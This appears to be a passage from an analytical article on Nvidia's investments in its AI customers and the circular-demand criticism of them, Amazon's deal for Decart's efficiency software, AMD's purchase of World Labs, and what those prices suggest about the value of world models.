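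Critics mainly argue that Nvidia pays for some of the demand it reports. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that a cynic could say Nvidia was "generating their own demand". He also called the company "double exposed", because a fall in AI spending would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its shares in AI companies. A 30% fall in the value of its July holdings would cost Nvidia about $30 billion, and it could not easily sell the half that was in private companies. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, called the strategy overreaching, according to Dina.

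Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, has described the investments as a flywheel, a process that sustains itself once it is moving. She also told analysts that Nvidia closely examines a customer's strength and plans before helping to finance its data center.

The best reply to the critics is that the customers have real uses for the chips and other investors willing to pay for them. Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI's $110 billion round in February, and other investors supplied almost three-quarters of the money. OpenAI raised that much even though Nvidia invested far less than the $100 billion in its earlier letter of intent, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

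Nvidia spent an average of $19.4 billion per quarter on shares and had sales of $115.8 billion in the latest quarter, according to its accounts. By this rough measure, the investments would explain only about 17% of those sales even if every dollar invested had come straight back as a chip purchase.

The possible effect on growth is larger. Nvidia's quarterly sales rose by $58.8 billion in a year, while its average quarterly spending on shares rose by $17.7 billion, or 30% of that increase. The money that came back as sales probably accounts for less than 30%, since some of the spending went to suppliers. For instance, Nvidia has committed at least $6.5 billion since March to companies that make optical components.

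However, Nvidia does more for its customers than buy their shares. It has also guaranteed $118 billion of other companies' obligations, including $105 billion for one data-center project in Ohio. Nvidia pays nothing on a guarantee unless the other company fails to pay, but the guarantee can help a project borrow money to buy chips. Those loans would not appear in the $58.1 billion. The investments cannot explain most of Nvidia's sales, but the guarantees make it hard to tell how much of the growth would continue without Nvidia's help.

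### How well the criticism fits Decart

Nvidia's reported investment of about $100 million in Decart was less than 0.2% of what it spent on shares in those nine months, and less than 0.1% of one quarter's sales. Decart could have spent all of it on GPUs without visibly affecting Nvidia's reported demand.

The Next Web called Decart "a sharper test" of Nvidia's usual pattern, because Decart's software also works on Amazon's and Google's chips. It did not report any promise by Decart to buy from Nvidia, and neither company has announced one.

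Some of the money Nvidia invested in Decart may have returned to Nvidia. Decart launched Oasis 3 on Nvidia chips in CoreWeave's cloud, and Nvidia had invested $2 billion in CoreWeave in January. Decart was therefore using money that came partly from Nvidia to pay another Nvidia-backed company for the use of Nvidia's chips. But Decart was also one of Amazon's largest AI-chip customers, so some of Nvidia's money may have paid for Amazon's Trainium chips.

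The reply to the critics is fairly convincing in Decart's case. Its optimization software had brought in revenue since 2023, and other investors supplied about two-thirds of the May round. Decart would almost certainly have rented Nvidia chips without Nvidia's investment, so the investment probably created little extra demand. The reply is weaker for Lucy and Oasis, which used a lot of computing power without evidence that customers would pay for it.

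Nvidia's later takeover offer suggests that it was more interested in Decart's software and engineers than in selling Decart chips. The software threatens Nvidia by making it easier to switch away from Nvidia's GPUs, and a stake would have given Nvidia a closer relationship with Decart.

Nvidia's stake in Decart did not stop Amazon, which makes competing chips, from acquiring Decart's software. Nvidia gains about $87 million if its shares are worth the estimated $187 million at Amazon's price. It would lose $116 million in revenue if a more competitive Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, reduced Nvidia's sales in one quarter by 0.1%.

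Amazon's relationship with Odyssey may fit the usual pattern better than its relationship with Decart did, since Odyssey uses Trainium and Amazon reportedly invested in it.

### Why AMD bought World Labs

Creating demand for chips cannot explain why a chip maker would buy a customer outright, because a company does not count sales to its own subsidiaries as revenue. AMD can therefore no longer report the chips it supplies to World Labs as sales to a customer.

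AMD and World Labs had worked together before the purchase. In a post quoted in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026), Li wrote that the companies began tuning World Labs' training and inference for AMD's GPUs in 2025. AMD invested in the February round, and in March its venture arm argued in *Investing in World Labs* (AMD, 2026) that generating text and pixels was no longer the hard part of AI. It predicted that the most important systems of the next decade would be able to perceive, generate and interact with three-dimensional environments.

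AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that building the next generation of computing platforms required a deep understanding of how models were changing. This is a plausible reason for a chip designer to own a model developer. A new chip takes years to design, so AMD has to guess well in advance what kinds of calculation customers will need. Researchers who are already building the next models can improve that guess.

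Li had a similar reason for selling. According to Dina (2026, *'AI is hobbled in efficiency'*), she wrote, "Without having a focused hardware effort, AI is hobbled in efficiency." Decart had given much the same reason for designing Lucy 2 around Trainium. AMD was therefore also paying for people who could fit models to its chips, so its purchase was more like Amazon's than the companies' products suggest.

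One difference is that AMD wants World Labs to keep developing its models. Li became AMD's chief scientist, and her co-founders Justin Johnson and Ben Mildenhall continue to lead the research with her. Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) reports that the purchase closed about six weeks after the announcement. If Amazon's purchase of Decart took as long, it would close in early January 2027.

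The world models also work differently from Decart's. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that places each image it receives at a position in three-dimensional space. The model then generates what a camera would see from any other position. World Labs says a scene stays the same however often the camera's path changes, whereas Decart's first Oasis replaced a player's surroundings after the player looked at the sky. The model can also export its scenes as 3D data.

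World Labs' examples follow camera paths that people designed in advance, and the longest video lasts a minute. Contrary Research attributes the difference to the customers each product serves. A game studio that wants a scene to edit and keep would choose World Labs' Marble, while a streamer or a driving simulator needs a model that responds live. The $8.2 billion price is therefore poor evidence of what Oasis might be worth.

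### What the two sales imply about world models

Amazon chose Decart's efficiency software, DOS, and not its world model, Oasis. Huxiu treats this as a sign that the market had overvalued world models that produce visible scenes, such as those of World Labs and Decart. It distinguishes these from models that make predictions in a compressed form without generating images, which AMI Labs, co-founded by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is developing. In Huxiu's view, AMD's purchase set a reference price for models that produce visible scenes, and Decart's founders probably lowered their hopes for Oasis and accepted Amazon's money for DOS.

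AMD paid $700 million more for World Labs than Amazon agreed to pay for Decart's technology and staff, so the prices don't support the broader claim that world models are worth less than efficiency software. The real gap may be wider, because Amazon will spread its payments over several years and tie them to targets.

World Labs also sold for 64% more than its reported February valuation of $5 billion. If that valuation was pre-money, the sale price was 37% above the post-money valuation. That is a good price for a company whose main products are world models, though AMD was buying Li and her team as well.

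Efficiency software looks better when each company's sale price is compared with the money it had raised. World Labs had raised $1.23 billion and sold for 6.7 times that. Decart sold for almost 17 times its total funding, even though it had also spent money on Lucy and Oasis.

Amazon's decision to leave Oasis out is weak evidence about world models in general, because Oasis 3 had serious faults and no disclosed revenue, and Amazon may have had no use for a driving simulator. The founders' agreement to leave both Oasis and Lucy behind is stronger evidence, because they knew the models better than any outsider. They may still have thought the models were promising but too expensive to develop alone.

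Buyers can also pay similar prices for very different reasons. Amazon can now use Decart's software to save money on its existing chips. An investor in world models might pay $8 billion for a 10% chance of building an $80 billion business, and much of that business would depend on robots and other products that few people have bought yet.

Investors still paid for that chance in 2026. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March, and Huxiu reports that two younger world-model companies, General Intuition and Embo, each announced more than $100 million in funding in the second half of the year. AMI's funding fits Huxiu's argument, because AMI's models are not the type Huxiu considers overvalued.

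Emulate is a better counterexample. Its founders had worked on world models at Google DeepMind, one of them as a principal researcher on Genie 3. They started the company in August, and by mid-September investors were discussing a pre-money valuation of $3 billion to $3.7 billion. The top of that range matches the best estimate of Decart's pre-money valuation in May, when Decart was more than two years old and had paying customers. But Dina noted that Emulate and the investors had not yet agreed on terms.

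These deals cannot show how investors reacted to Amazon's choice. The Emulate talks became public before AMD announced its purchase, and Reactor's new investors joined a week after AMD's announcement, seven weeks before Amazon's announcement. The price of a new round for a company like Emulate in 2027 would be a fairer test.

The cost of running world models may also matter more as the models become easier to get. In the same week that AMD announced its purchase, Runway released a world model with open weights, which anyone can download, Shao reported. A free model makes it harder for competitors to charge for similar ones, but its users still have to pay for chips, a cost Reactor hopes to reduce. Reactor's chief executive, Alberto Taiuti, said the company began with the question of how to run a world model once it exists.
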